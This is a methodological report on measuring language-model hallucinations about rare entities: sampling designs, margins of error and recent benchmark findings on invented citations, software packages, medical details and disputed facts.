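The *target quantity* is the figure an evaluation sets out to estimate, defined by the cases it covers and the weight each one gets. Suppose a model gives false answers to 5% of questions about head entities, 20% about torso entities and 60% about tail entities. Users ask about the head 90% of the time, the torso 9% and the tail 1%. But only 1% of entities are in the head, while 9% are in the torso and 90% in the tail. Suppose a false answer about a tail entity does 20 times as much harm as any other false answer. The table shows four error rates that a tester could report for this model.

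| Weighting | Weights (head, torso, tail) | Error rate | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| By user traffic | 90%, 9%, 1% | 6.9% | Whether a new version gives users fewer false answers overall |
| Equally by entity | 1%, 9%, 90% | 55.9% | Whether the model can write an entry for every entity in a directory |
| By expected harm | 75.6%, 7.6%, 16.8% | 15.4% | Which errors to reduce first |
| Worst stratum only | 0%, 0%, 100% | 60% | Whether any group of questions falls below a minimum standard |

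The harm weights are the traffic shares multiplied by the harm per error, scaled so that the weights add up to 100%. Tail questions are 1% of traffic but produce 9% of the false answers and 66% of the harm.

The factor of 20 is invented, and testers will rarely have a measured one, but they can calculate the factor at which a decision would change. In this example, tail errors do more total harm than head errors if each tail error is more than 7.5 times as harmful as a head error. A single factor for the whole tail is also too simple, because tail errors range from wrong birthplaces to wrong drug doses. A safety evaluation should therefore group questions by the harm an error could do as well as by rarity.

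Results on real data can also depend on whether the average weights each use or each item equally. Born and colleagues calculated both averages for invented medical codes, and the two rates differed because models repeated a few invented codes often and produced most of the others only a few times.

### What people ask about

Weighting by traffic requires evidence about what users ask, and little of it is public. In *WildHallucinations*, Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) took the names of people, places, products and other entities from one million conversations between users and chatbots. They removed ambiguous names and names for which a web search found no usable pages, which left 7,917 entities, from Nigeria and Crohn's disease to the Jeyam Driving School. The search found no Wikipedia page for 52% of these entities, so a test built from Wikipedia could miss about half of them.

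The researchers asked 15 models for a paragraph about each entity, then used an automated checker to split each paragraph into single claims and compare them with the web pages. All eight models they examined more closely wrote fewer fully supported paragraphs about entities without Wikipedia pages. Models without web search also did worse on rarer names, meaning those to which Llama 3 8B assigned a lower probability.

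These models date from 2024. The 52% is a share of entities, so Nigeria and the driving school count once each, however often users mention them. Entities without Wikipedia pages therefore probably account for less than 52% of mentions. But the test leaves out entities with no usable web pages, which are likely to be the hardest.

More recently, *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 real exchanges between users and 25 models but did not sort them by rarity. It found hallucinations in 31.4% of the exchanges, including replies that contradicted the user's input or the earlier conversation. Rates were highest for mathematics and dates, at 60% each, so many errors in everyday use may have little to do with rare entities.

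*K-FinHallu* (2026) reports on a Korean financial assistant that retrieves documents before it answers. Human assessors flagged 960 of its 2,265 responses as errors. Experts then inspected 434 of the flagged responses and confirmed 224 as hallucinations. The researchers applied that proportion to all 960 flagged responses and estimated that 21.9% of the assistant's responses contained a hallucination. The estimate assumes that the assessors flagged every hallucination. If 5% of the other 1,305 responses contained one, the rate would be about 25%.

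Simulated users are a doubtful substitute for real ones. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) found more hallucinations in conversations with people than with simulated users, and the people tended to ask for specifics such as the web address of a course. But the people judged their own conversations, while outside annotators judged the simulated ones, so the change of judges may explain part of the difference.

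None of these studies measures what share of questions concerns rare entities. A developer could measure this by randomly sampling logged questions, identifying the entity in each one and looking up its popularity.

### A design with 3,000 questions

Suppose a tester can ask the model in the first table at most 3,000 questions. *Proportional allocation* divides them among the strata by share of traffic, giving 2,700 head questions, 270 torso questions and 30 tail questions.

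If a stratum has *n* questions and an error rate *p*, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the estimate) is √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*), and the 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that. For the tail, with 30 questions and an error rate of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 30), or 8.9 percentage points, and the margin is 17.5 points. A measured rate of 60% would be compatible with a true rate from about 42% to 78%. If a new version of the model gave false answers to 75% of tail questions, this test would usually fail to distinguish it from the old one.

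*Equal allocation* gives each stratum 1,000 questions, which cuts the tail margin to 3.0 points. The tester can no longer pool the answers, though. The model would give 50 + 200 + 600 = 850 false answers, or 28.3% of the test, which is four times the rate users experience. To correct this, the tester weights each stratum's measured error rate *p_k* by its share of traffic *w_k*:

overall error rate = Σ *w_k* *p_k* = 0.9 × 5% + 0.09 × 20% + 0.01 × 60% = 6.9%

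standard error = √(Σ *w_k*² *p_k*(1 − *p_k*) / *n_k*)

Moving from proportional to equal allocation raises this standard error from 0.45 to 0.63 points. The loss of precision is small because even 1,000 head questions measure the head error rate well.

*Neyman allocation* minimises the standard error of the overall error rate by making each stratum's number of questions proportional to its weight times the standard deviation of its scores. When each answer is scored as either an error or not, that standard deviation is √(*p_k*(1 − *p_k*)), where *p_k* is the stratum's error rate.

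| | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions (head, torso, tail) | 2,700, 270, 30 | 2,482, 456, 62 | 1,000 each |
| Margin on head error | 0.8 points | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Margin on torso error | 4.8 points | 3.7 points | 2.5 points |
| Margin on tail error | 17.5 points | 12.2 points | 3.0 points |
| Standard error of overall rate | 0.45 points | 0.43 points | 0.63 points |

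Neyman allocation is optimal only for estimating the overall rate. It assigns just 62 questions to the tail, because a stratum with 1% of the weight can hardly affect the total. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the version for unequal costs, which divides each stratum's allocation by the square root of its cost per question. If a tail question cost four times as much to check as any other, the same budget would cover only about 30 of them.

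Neyman allocation also depends on error rates that the tester doesn't know before the test. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that proportional allocation can be justified without them, because it minimises a bound on chance error that holds for any error rates.

A tester can estimate the error rates from a small pilot, but the estimates can be misleading. If the first five tail answers are all false, the tail appears to have no variation, and a simple rule that allocates questions by estimated variation would assign the remaining questions to other strata. To avoid this, Morikawa and colleagues randomly draw a plausible value for each stratum's variation before each new question, then use those values to choose the question's stratum. A stratum with little data can still get a high value, so it keeps receiving questions. When they replayed the method on a set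 of online comments, its squared error was 7% to 14% lower than with equal allocation. Simple rules based on small pilots could be more than ten times worse than the ideal.

Equal allocation is usually the better choice for a safety evaluation focused on rare entities. It needs no pilot and makes the tail estimate nearly six times as precise as proportional allocation does.

### When a test finds few errors or none

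If a model makes no errors in *n* independent trials from a stratum, the usual formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. A better 95% upper bound on the true error rate is about 3/*n*. A model with error rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)^*n* chance of making no errors in *n* trials, and this chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

If a model makes no errors on *n* randomly sampled questions, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is about 3/*n*. This bound is 10% with 30 questions and 0.3% with 1,000. To support a claim that a model gives fewer than one false drug dose in 10,000 answers, a tester would need about 30,000 questions with no errors. If one error occurred, the bound would rise to about 4.7/*n*.

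*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the usual confidence interval formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, because it relies on the central limit theorem, which holds well only for large samples. Better methods for small samples include the Wilson score interval. If a model makes no errors on 30 questions, the Wilson interval for its error rate runs from 0% to about 11%.

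### Defining rarity and writing the questions

A narrow margin of error is of little use if the strata or the questions are faulty. Testers should set the rarity cut-offs before they see any answers, because otherwise they could define the tail as whatever the model got wrong. Li's tiers of obscurity can't be used to test whether rarity causes errors, because they too depend on which models could answer each question.

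Testers should also use more than one proxy for rarity, because each can misclassify entities. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, from July 2026, introduced NameRank, a score for how many of 36 models recognise an entity. Citation counts and similar measures explained only about a fifth of the variation in how well models recognised working researchers. Heavy use was also a poor guide. A Chinese website that tracked US visa appointments had nearly a million users at its peak, but only 39% of the models recognised it, apparently because people passed on what the site did without writing much about it by name. If the accuracy gap between common and rare entities persists under two or three proxies, rarity is a more convincing explanation for it.

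Every stratum should have the same mix of question templates, as in the Head-to-Tail test. Each question also needs enough detail to rule out namesakes. For example, NameRank's fixed prompt includes the entity's role, affiliation and field, and its judge gives no credit for repeating them.

Testers should put more effort into reference answers for rare entities, where existing sources are less reliable. They should also recheck a random sample of all graded answers, including those graded automatically, because rechecking only the apparent errors would miss wrong answers that were graded correct. Zhao and colleagues reviewed the claims their checker had marked as unsupported for 50 entities and found that roughly a fifth to a quarter were not mistakes. If a fifth of the answers graded false in the worked design were grading mistakes, the true error rate for rare entities would be 48% instead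 of 60%. That difference is four times the sampling margin, and a larger test would not remove it.

Invented entities can serve as controls. NameRank includes made-up people, tools and papers, and puts them through the same process as real ones. Invented people and tools scored at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, so plausible inventions rarely fooled the judge. Invented papers scored 0.06, because a descriptive title lets a model guess what the paper is about. NameRank subtracts this baseline where it matters. But it doesn't separate abstentions from fabricated biographies, since both score zero.

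Finally, the questions should be new and private. Publishing a test makes its facts less rare, since even a few copies on the web could multiply the number of documents that state them. In July 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, announced a programme that tests models on datasets developers cannot see. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, outside experts can contribute datasets and receive comparative results. A hospital, for example, could submit questions about rare diseases.

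### Several questions about one entity

Writing ten questions about one obscure composer takes less work than writing one about each of ten composers, because the checker has to find the sources only once. But a model that confuses the composer with a namesake may get all ten wrong, so the ten answers provide less information than ten independent ones.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) measured how much the standard error on existing benchmarks rises when the calculation accounts for groups of related questions. On DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, it rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it rose from 0.86 to 1.62.

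For groups of *m* questions whose scores have a correlation of ρ, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. If the 1,000 tail questions cover only 100 entities, with ten questions each and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 3.7. The test is then only as informative as about 270 independent questions, and the margin of error for the tail rises from 3.0 to 5.8 points.

Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* that the need for this adjustment depends on the study's design. If testers first sampled entities and then wrote several questions about each, they should adjust standard errors for clustering by entity. The adjustment is unreliable with few entities, so the safest design for a small stratum is one question per entity.

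### Estimating what the test set has missed

Even a large test set will miss some parts of a field. The Good-Turing method estimates the share of users' questions that concern those parts. Suppose a tester draws 3,000 questions at random from a medical chatbot's log and labels each with the disease it concerns. If 240 diseases appear exactly once, about 240/3,000 = 8% of further questions will be about diseases missing from the sample. Because the sample is random, its overall error rate is still a fair estimate for all traffic, including those questions. But the tester has no evidence about how the model handles any one of the missing diseases.

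The calculation needs counts from a random sample of traffic. If a tester deliberately includes one question per entity, every entity will be a singleton and the estimate will be a meaningless 100%. With equal allocation, the tester should calculate the estimate separately for each stratum, then weight the results by each stratum's share of traffic. If a random sample of 1,000 questions from each stratum contained 20 singletons in the head, 300 in the torso and 900 in the tail, the missing shares would be 2%, 30% and 90%. The weighted total is 5.4%, whereas pooling the counts would give 41%.

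The same method applies to kinds of failure. Suppose a tester sorts 200 randomly sampled false answers by their apparent cause, such as confusing two entities with the same name, and 12 causes appear only once. About 6% of further false answers would have a cause the tester has not yet seen. This figure depends on how finely the tester divides the causes, so the tester should fix the categories in advance.

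### Random sampling and automated search

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find examples of failure if most answers are correct. Automated search finds them faster by concentrating on areas where a model has already failed. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, built such a search over 28.8 million paragraphs of English Wikipedia. It works in four steps:

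1. Pick 40 random paragraphs, have GPT-4o write questions about each, and put the questions to the model under test.
2. Note the paragraphs on which the model gets more than half of the questions wrong.
3. Find other paragraphs with similar content and test the model on 40 of those.
4. Repeat until the budget runs out, dropping starting points that lead to few new errors.

On average, the eight tested models made errors on 38% of the questions from this search and 30% of an equal number of questions from an earlier program called AutoBencher. For DeepSeek-V3, the figures were 42% and 26%. Both programs look for questions that a model will get wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often it is wrong about facts in Wikipedia. A better search would produce a higher error rate for the same model.

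A search for a model's errors can also collect questions whose reference answers are wrong, because a correct answer to such a question is scored as an error. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) generates questions from a database of facts and lists the database's quality as a limitation. In Song and colleagues' test, people checked 1,000 questions and found that every answer agreed with its source paragraph, but that check can't reveal mistakes in the paragraph itself.

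The two methods work well together. A search might suggest that a model often invents details about provincial court cases. The tester can then define those cases as a stratum and draw new questions from it at random to estimate the error rate. Reusing the questions from the search would make the estimate too high.

### The cost of tail questions

Tail questions cost more to write and check than head questions, especially in medicine or law, so equal allocation may be too expensive. If a tail question costs $20 and any other costs $2, the proportional design would cost $6,540 and the equal one $24,000. A compromise with 300 tail questions and 2,700 others would cost $11,400 and have a margin of error of 5.5 points on tail questions. Most of the gain in precision therefore comes from the first few hundred tail questions.

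Existing methods can reduce the amount of checking. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a smaller model answers each question ten times, and experts check more of the questions from groups where its answers vary. This method achieved the same precision on the overall score with 22.9% fewer expert labels on average. However, it was tested on exam-style benchmarks, and a sample that gives a precise overall score may not give a precise score for rare cases.

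When comparing two versions of a model, testers can get a more precise result from the same number of questions by asking both versions the same ones. Suppose tail error falls from 60% to 55%. With a separate set of 1,000 questions for each version, the margin of error on the difference is 4.3 points. If both versions answer the same 1,000 questions and their scores have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is 3.1 points. Miller recommends paired comparisons for this reason.

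### The number of possible strata

The number of ways to divide a test has no obvious limit. Badhe and colleagues' survey describes rarity of language, culture, specialist field and period, and these overlap. Three levels of each would create 81 strata. A test of 3,000 questions would then have about 37 in each, and an error rate of 60% in one stratum would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 16 percentage points.

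Small strata also produce false alarms. If 20 strata each had 30 questions and a true error rate of 20%, the worst observed error rate would typically be about a third by chance. A developer who investigated only the worst result would often be investigating random variation.

Testers can choose a few strata in advance, each tied to a decision, such as whether to let a model answer questions about rare diseases without search. They can record other properties of each question and use a statistical model to estimate the effect of each property without needing questions for every combination. If a model seems to do poorly on a group they hadn't planned to compare, they should test that group again with new questions before drawing a conclusion.

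Searching for errors and collecting user reports can reveal some weaknesses outside the chosen strata, but no sampling plan is guaranteed to include the worst group.

### Official guidance

Current guidance supports most of these practices in general terms. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (February 2026) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the questions in a test, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider set of similar questions. Generalized accuracy needs a wider interval because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

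This distinction corrects the margin of error, but the tester still has to choose the weights. If 90% of a benchmark's questions are about famous entities, its generalized accuracy describes performance on more questions with the same mix. NIST also recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which separate question difficulty from the ability of the language models being tested. In data from 22 language models, this method often gave narrower intervals than simpler ones, though it relies on more assumptions. It can also estimate the effect of popularity without a separate stratum for each level.

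NIST has also drafted AI 800-2, a guide to running benchmark tests, and invited comments until March 31, 2026. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the guide's three stages as defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results.

In July 2026 a network of nine countries and the European Union built on that draft with guidance for outside evaluators. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises them to define precisely what they are measuring before testing, and to measure each component of it separately. It also recommends checking automatic graders against human judgments on a representative sample and weighing statistical power against cost. The advice on components supports scoring factual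 accuracy on rare entities separately, but it does not specify strata or a minimum number of questions.

The same document notes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to show external validity, meaning that their results hold under real conditions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. A developer that used a test of famous entities to support a claim about all factual questions would have trouble showing external validity.

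### A minimal report

A report on rare entities should give each stratum's results as well as the weighted total. The table uses the equal allocation from the worked design. It adds made-up figures for abstentions and 300 questions about invented entities. Each question is about a different entity. Margins of error are at 95% confidence.

| | Head | Torso | Tail | Invented | Weighted by traffic |
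|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 90% | 9% | 1% | not weighted | 100% |
| Questions | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Entities | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 300 | 3,000 |
| Correct | 93% | 70% | 15% | none possible | 90.2% |
| False | 5% (±1.4) | 20% (±2.5) | 60% (±3.0) | 35% (±5.4) | 6.9% (±1.2) |
| Abstained | 2% | 10% | 25% | 65% | 3.0% |
| False, as a share of answers given | 5% | 22% | 80% | 100% | 7% |

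A few notes should accompany the table:

- the target quantity, and the source and date of the traffic shares
- the stand-in for rarity and its cut-offs
- the model version, the prompt, and whether the model could search
- how often human checkers disagreed with the grader or found a faulty reference answer
- the Good-Turing estimate of the traffic that the test set misses

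## Which factual failures to expect from frontier models

A developer who knows that a model is less accurate about rare entities still has to decide which mistakes to look for. The evidence on rarity, recall and abstention suggests five kinds. The table lists them as predictions, any of which could be wrong.

| Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| Models state false details about little-known people | Models make no more false claims about little-known people than about famous ones |
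| Models invent or misdescribe legal cases and papers, especially obscure ones | Citations hold up when checked, or errors are as common for famous cases and papers |
| Models invent software packages and functions, especially for less-used languages and libraries | Rates are the same for popular and unpopular ones |
| Models make more errors about rare diseases and seldom-used drugs | Matched questions about common ones produce as many errors |
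| Models give only one side of a disputed obscure fact | Models report every documented account, however few pages mention it |

Most of these predictions combine two claims, that the failure happens and that rarity makes it more common. Researchers have usually observed the failure itself, but the effect of rarity is often an inference from measurements on older and smaller models.

### False details about little-known people

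People have complained to regulators and sued developers over false statements that chatbots made about them, including accusations of invented crimes. Such cases prove that the failure happens but not how often. Calculating a rate would require knowing how many answers chatbots gave about private individuals, which only the developers could count. The number of complaints also depends on how many people discover what a chatbot tells others about them.

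A researcher can measure the failure directly by asking models about someone whose life the researcher knows in full. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 33 models for a "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false claims about himself. He is a software researcher known in his field but not to the public, and he knows of nobody else with his name.

Thirteen models made no false claims, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Nineteen made two or more. Gemini 3 Pro made four, Kimi K2 eight, Grok 4 nine, and the small open model GPT-OSS 20B at least ten. Many of the errors were close to the truth. Several models dated his 2008 doctorate to 2007 or 2009, and two credited him with GenProg, a program-repair tool that he did not create. Grok 4 added awards he never won and an interest in photography.

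The thirteen clean results show that frontier models don't always confabulate about little-known people. But each model wrote only one biography, so a clean result is weak evidence of how often that model confabulates. A model that put false details in 95% of such biographies would still have a 5% chance of writing one without any.

Monperrus also did not divide the error counts by the number of claims in each biography, and the longest response was eight times as long as the shortest. GPT-5-nano wrote the shortest and made no errors, while GPT-OSS 20B wrote the longest and made the most. Some of the error-free results may therefore reflect caution more than knowledge. Two other results support this, since the older o4-mini made seven false claims, while GPT-5-mini, which abstained far more readily on SimpleQA, made none.

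Monperrus is also a fairly easy subject. Active researchers have papers and staff pages online, and Monperrus has no namesakes, which are a common source of error. If models confabulate most about half-familiar names, a frontier model probably does worst on people with a much smaller online presence.

Repeating the test with hundreds of people would take a lot of time if each had to read 33 biographies. Monperrus tried giving other models a list of the known false claims and asking which ones appeared in each biography. Gemini 3 Pro found 88% of them, and 99% of the matches it reported were right. GPT-4o-mini found only 34%. This method can't detect a false claim missing from the list, so the subject would still have to read at least some of the biographies.

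### Invented and misdescribed cases and papers

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing citations that a model made up. Tallies of such filings, like counts of complaints, don't give an error rate because they leave out the total number of filings for which lawyers used a model. A tally of 1,000 filings with invented cases would be 1% of 100,000 such filings but 0.01% of ten million. The tally could also grow while models improved, because more lawyers used them or more judges checked.

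A tally probably misses real cases that don't support the argument more often than it misses invented ones. An opposing lawyer who can't find a case in any database will suspect that it is invented, but has to read a real case to notice that it doesn't support the argument.

Fan and colleagues measured both types of error with HalluHard, their benchmark of long conversations. Its 950 opening questions cover law, research, medical guidelines and programming. A second language model plays the user and writes two follow-up questions. Every prompt includes an instruction to cite sources.

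For law, research and medicine, HalluHard uses an automated judge that samples up to five cited claims from each answer, searches online for each source and reads its text. A claim counts as a hallucination if its source does not exist as cited or does not fully support it. The hallucination rate in these fields is the share of checked claims that are hallucinations, out of at most 1,500 per model and field.

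Under this strict standard, a true statement with the wrong source fails, and so does a citation of a real case with the wrong year. In one example, a model cited the right paper for SimpleQA but said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, when the paper requires answers that do not change over time. The judge is imperfect. On about 120 claims from research answers, it agreed with human annotators 97% of the time about whether a source existed and 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim.

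Without web search, Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 44.8% of the legal claims and 84.0% of the research claims. GPT-5.2 with reasoning failed on 33.5% and 75.3%. On the research claims, both models misdescribed a real paper more often than they cited a source that did not exist as cited. For Opus 4.5, 38.6% of the research claims had a source that did not exist as cited, and the remaining failures, 45.4% of the claims, had a real source that did not support the claim. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 28.1% and 47.2%.

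Fan and colleagues suggest that many web pages repeat a paper's title, while the details usually appear only in the paper itself. A paper can have a high entity count *n(e)* while the pair count *n(e, a)* for one of its findings is close to one. A model could then cite a well-known paper correctly but misstate its findings.

These results don't settle how obscurity affects accuracy. Many of the legal questions concern general rules, such as when a court would admit testimony about a defendant's travel plans, and a model can answer them by citing famous cases. The researchers wrote half of the research questions from papers with 5 to 30 citations and half from papers with more than 1,000, but the published rates combine the two. On a separate set of short questions, models had more trouble with obscure papers than with invented ones, but that comparison included no famous papers, so it can't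 show whether models do worse on obscure papers than on famous ones.

Models were wrong more often in these fields as conversations grew longer, partly because they repeated their own mistakes. Of 166 incorrect references that GPT-5.2 gave in its first research answers, 34 reappeared later in the conversation. For Opus 4.5, 10 of 256 reappeared.

On the legal questions, more reasoning lowered the error rate for GPT-5.2 but not for Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's rate fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 25.7% at high effort, although it was higher at medium effort than at low. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at every level, but its answers contained more claims at higher effort. The judge extracted 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high effort, which implies that the number of failed claims rose from about 550 to about 650.

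### Invented packages and functions

Programmers usually handle common tasks by installing a package, which is code that someone else has published, and calling its functions. A model can invent a package, or invent a function or option for a real one. HalluHard gives the example of an instruction to install "pandas-pro", a made-up extension of the popular data tool pandas.

For programming, HalluHard's rate is the share of responses with at least one such invention, so it isn't comparable with the rates for claims. Each language has about 150 responses per model. The table shows results without web search.

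| | Python | R | Elixir | Scala |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning | 49% | 60% | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5 without reasoning | 29% | 47% | 62% | 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21% | 21% | 42% | 42% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 30% | 29% | 35% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20% | 30% | 23% | 29% |

Python, the most widely used of the four languages, had the lowest rate in 15 of the 17 configurations that Fan and colleagues tested and tied for the lowest in another. Of the five predictions, this one has the clearest support for an effect of rarity. But the gaps are much smaller in some of the stronger models. With 150 responses, a rate of 30% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so GPT-5.2's results are compatible with no difference between languages.

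Language is a coarse measure of rarity, since Python also has thousands of obscure packages. The questions may also differ in difficulty. One asks for five Scala libraries that implement a particular method of keeping servers synchronised. If fewer than five exist, a model that lists five has to invent the rest. Counting how often each package appears in public code would separate the package's rarity from that of its language.

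Invented functions were more common than invented packages or failed imports. They are usually less dangerous, because the program stops with an error when it reaches a function that doesn't exist. An invented package can be a security risk if models often suggest the same name, because an attacker can publish harmful code under that name, and anyone who runs the model's installation command will download it. The risk grows when an AI agent runs the command itself. HalluHard's rates do not measure this risk, because they combine all three kinds of invention and do not show whether an invented name recurs.

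### Rare diseases and seldom-used drugs

There is strong evidence that models err on medical details, but mostly indirect evidence that they err more on rare conditions. Without search, every model in HalluHard failed on more than 70% of its cited claims about medical guidelines, and Claude Opus 4.5 failed on 85.6%. Those failures include correct medical statements with the wrong source, so 85.6% is not the share of its advice that was false. The questions come from published guidelines, such as one about how protein kinase inhibitors treat cancer, and are not sorted by how common the condition or treatment is.

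In *MHB*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models on medical conversations and case reports with traps inserted. Sixty doctors checked the material. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4, had a hallucination rate of 29.1%, and some open models exceeded 57%. All the models did poorly on fabricated medical data and nonexistent guidelines.

A non-existent guideline is an invented first-seen entity, so these results confirm that models accept false premises in medicine as they do elsewhere. But Lu and colleagues designed the cases to cause errors, so the 29.1% does not estimate how often doctors would encounter errors. It also does not compare rare diseases with common ones.

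In experiments with drug names, swapping generic names for brand names lowered exam scores, and a small open model relied more on the ending of a drug's name when the drug was rarer in its training text. A model that guesses from the ending can identify a drug's class and still get its dose or interactions wrong. Frontier models may do this for rarely used drugs, but this is an inference from those results.

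The prediction could fail for some facts even if rarity matters in general. A rarely prescribed drug still has an official label, and many websites copy labels, so its standard dose may appear in more training documents than one would expect from how seldom it is prescribed. Its interaction with another uncommon drug may appear in only one case report. Researchers who ranked drugs by number of prescriptions could therefore find no effect of rarity on questions about standard doses, but a large effect on questions about interactions.

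### One-sided answers about disputed facts

When sources disagree, a model can give a well-supported answer and still mislead by leaving out the alternative. In August 2026, *Blind Men and the Elephant* introduced ElephantBench to measure this. Its facts come from web pages that a standard quality filter would remove from training text. A language model compared related pages and marked pairs that gave incompatible answers to the same question. For example, one page gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910 and another as 27 August.

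The researchers generated 8,254 questions from these disagreements and kept 1,094. They kept a question only if authoritative sources other than the original pages supported both answers, and human reviewers checked the result. Models answered from memory. An answer with no errors was complete if it included every documented account and partial if it included only some of them. All other answers failed.

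| | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.0% | 52.2% | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32.0% | 64.1% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Kimi K3 scored highest of 32 models, but its lead over the next two is within the margin of error. The leading models gave at least one documented answer and nothing incorrect on nearly 98% of the questions. They would therefore score almost perfectly on a benchmark that accepted any documented answer.

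The prediction also implies that models should omit an account more often when fewer documents support it. To test this, the researchers counted the pages supporting each account in their own collection of web text. Complete answers were about 15 percentage points more frequent when support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher. More support for the more common account was mainly associated with fewer failed answers and more partial ones. These results are only associations because the collection is not the training text of any tested model, but they match what one would predict from the pair count for each answer separately.

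The rarity of the fact mattered more here than the rarity of the entity. Mother Teresa is famous, and only the second birth date given for her is obscure. Models gave complete answers to 38.7% of questions about people, organisations and events, but only 6.2% of those about consumer products. Famous people's lives probably attract more writers who mention both versions of a fact.

Some partial answers may be better than complete ones. If the second birth date is a mistake that several websites copied, a model that gives only the first has made no error. The researchers acknowledge that a documented account may still reflect a source's error. The benchmark therefore measures whether models can recall a disagreement, but a user would need to know about it only when the evidence does not settle it.

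At least one of the 32 models gave a complete answer, with both accounts, to 81.2% of the questions. No model did so for the other 206, but at least one model avoided failing on each of them. Reasoning raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete answers by 14 points, which suggests that the model had stored many of the second accounts but failed to recall them without it. In a few cases reasoning had the opposite effect, because the model treated one account as the consensus and left out the other.

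### Whether web search removes the problem

When a model lacks a fact or can't recall it, it can look it up, which works very well for short questions with a clear answer. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA correctly. About 3% of that benchmark's reference answers are probably wrong, so little room for improvement remains. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* also reports that search tools helped on Google's test of factual accuracy.

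Results were mixed for the longer answers in HalluHard. The table shows the HalluHard hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues tested with and without search.

| | Opus 4.5, no search | Opus 4.5, search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, no search | GPT-5.2 with reasoning, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
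| Medicine | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Programming | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate and cut GPT-5.2's by more than a quarter. It did not help Opus 4.5 with programming or GPT-5.2 with law, where the rates rose slightly, though the increases are small enough to be due to chance.

The results on the research questions show which errors search fixed. In the next table, a faulty reference is one that does not exist as cited. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

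| | Faulty reference | Real reference, unsupported claim | Unsupported claims among those with a real reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 24% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 47.2% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 49% |

Search removed most of the faulty references from both models' answers. But for GPT-5.2, the share of claims citing a real source that did not support them hardly changed, because although each real source was more likely to support its claim, the answers also contained more real sources. A user who checked only that the papers existed would find the answers far more trustworthy, even though nearly half of the real papers did not fully support the claims.

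Fan and colleagues suggest that the remaining errors occurred because the models could not open PDF files from their search results. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so a model might have found a paper without being able to read the relevant page. GPT cited research papers more often, while Claude cited more encyclopedic sources, which are easier to open. If this explanation is right, better tools for reading documents should reduce these errors, and models released since the study may already have such tools.

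Search can also go wrong before a model reads anything. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test in which six models with web search answered questions about BBC news in six languages. It explains that a mistaken name in the question makes a correct answer harder to find, and that a retrieved page may lack the facts needed or be in a language the model handles badly. Obscure entities plausibly worsen each problem, since users misspell unfamiliar names and the only source may be local.

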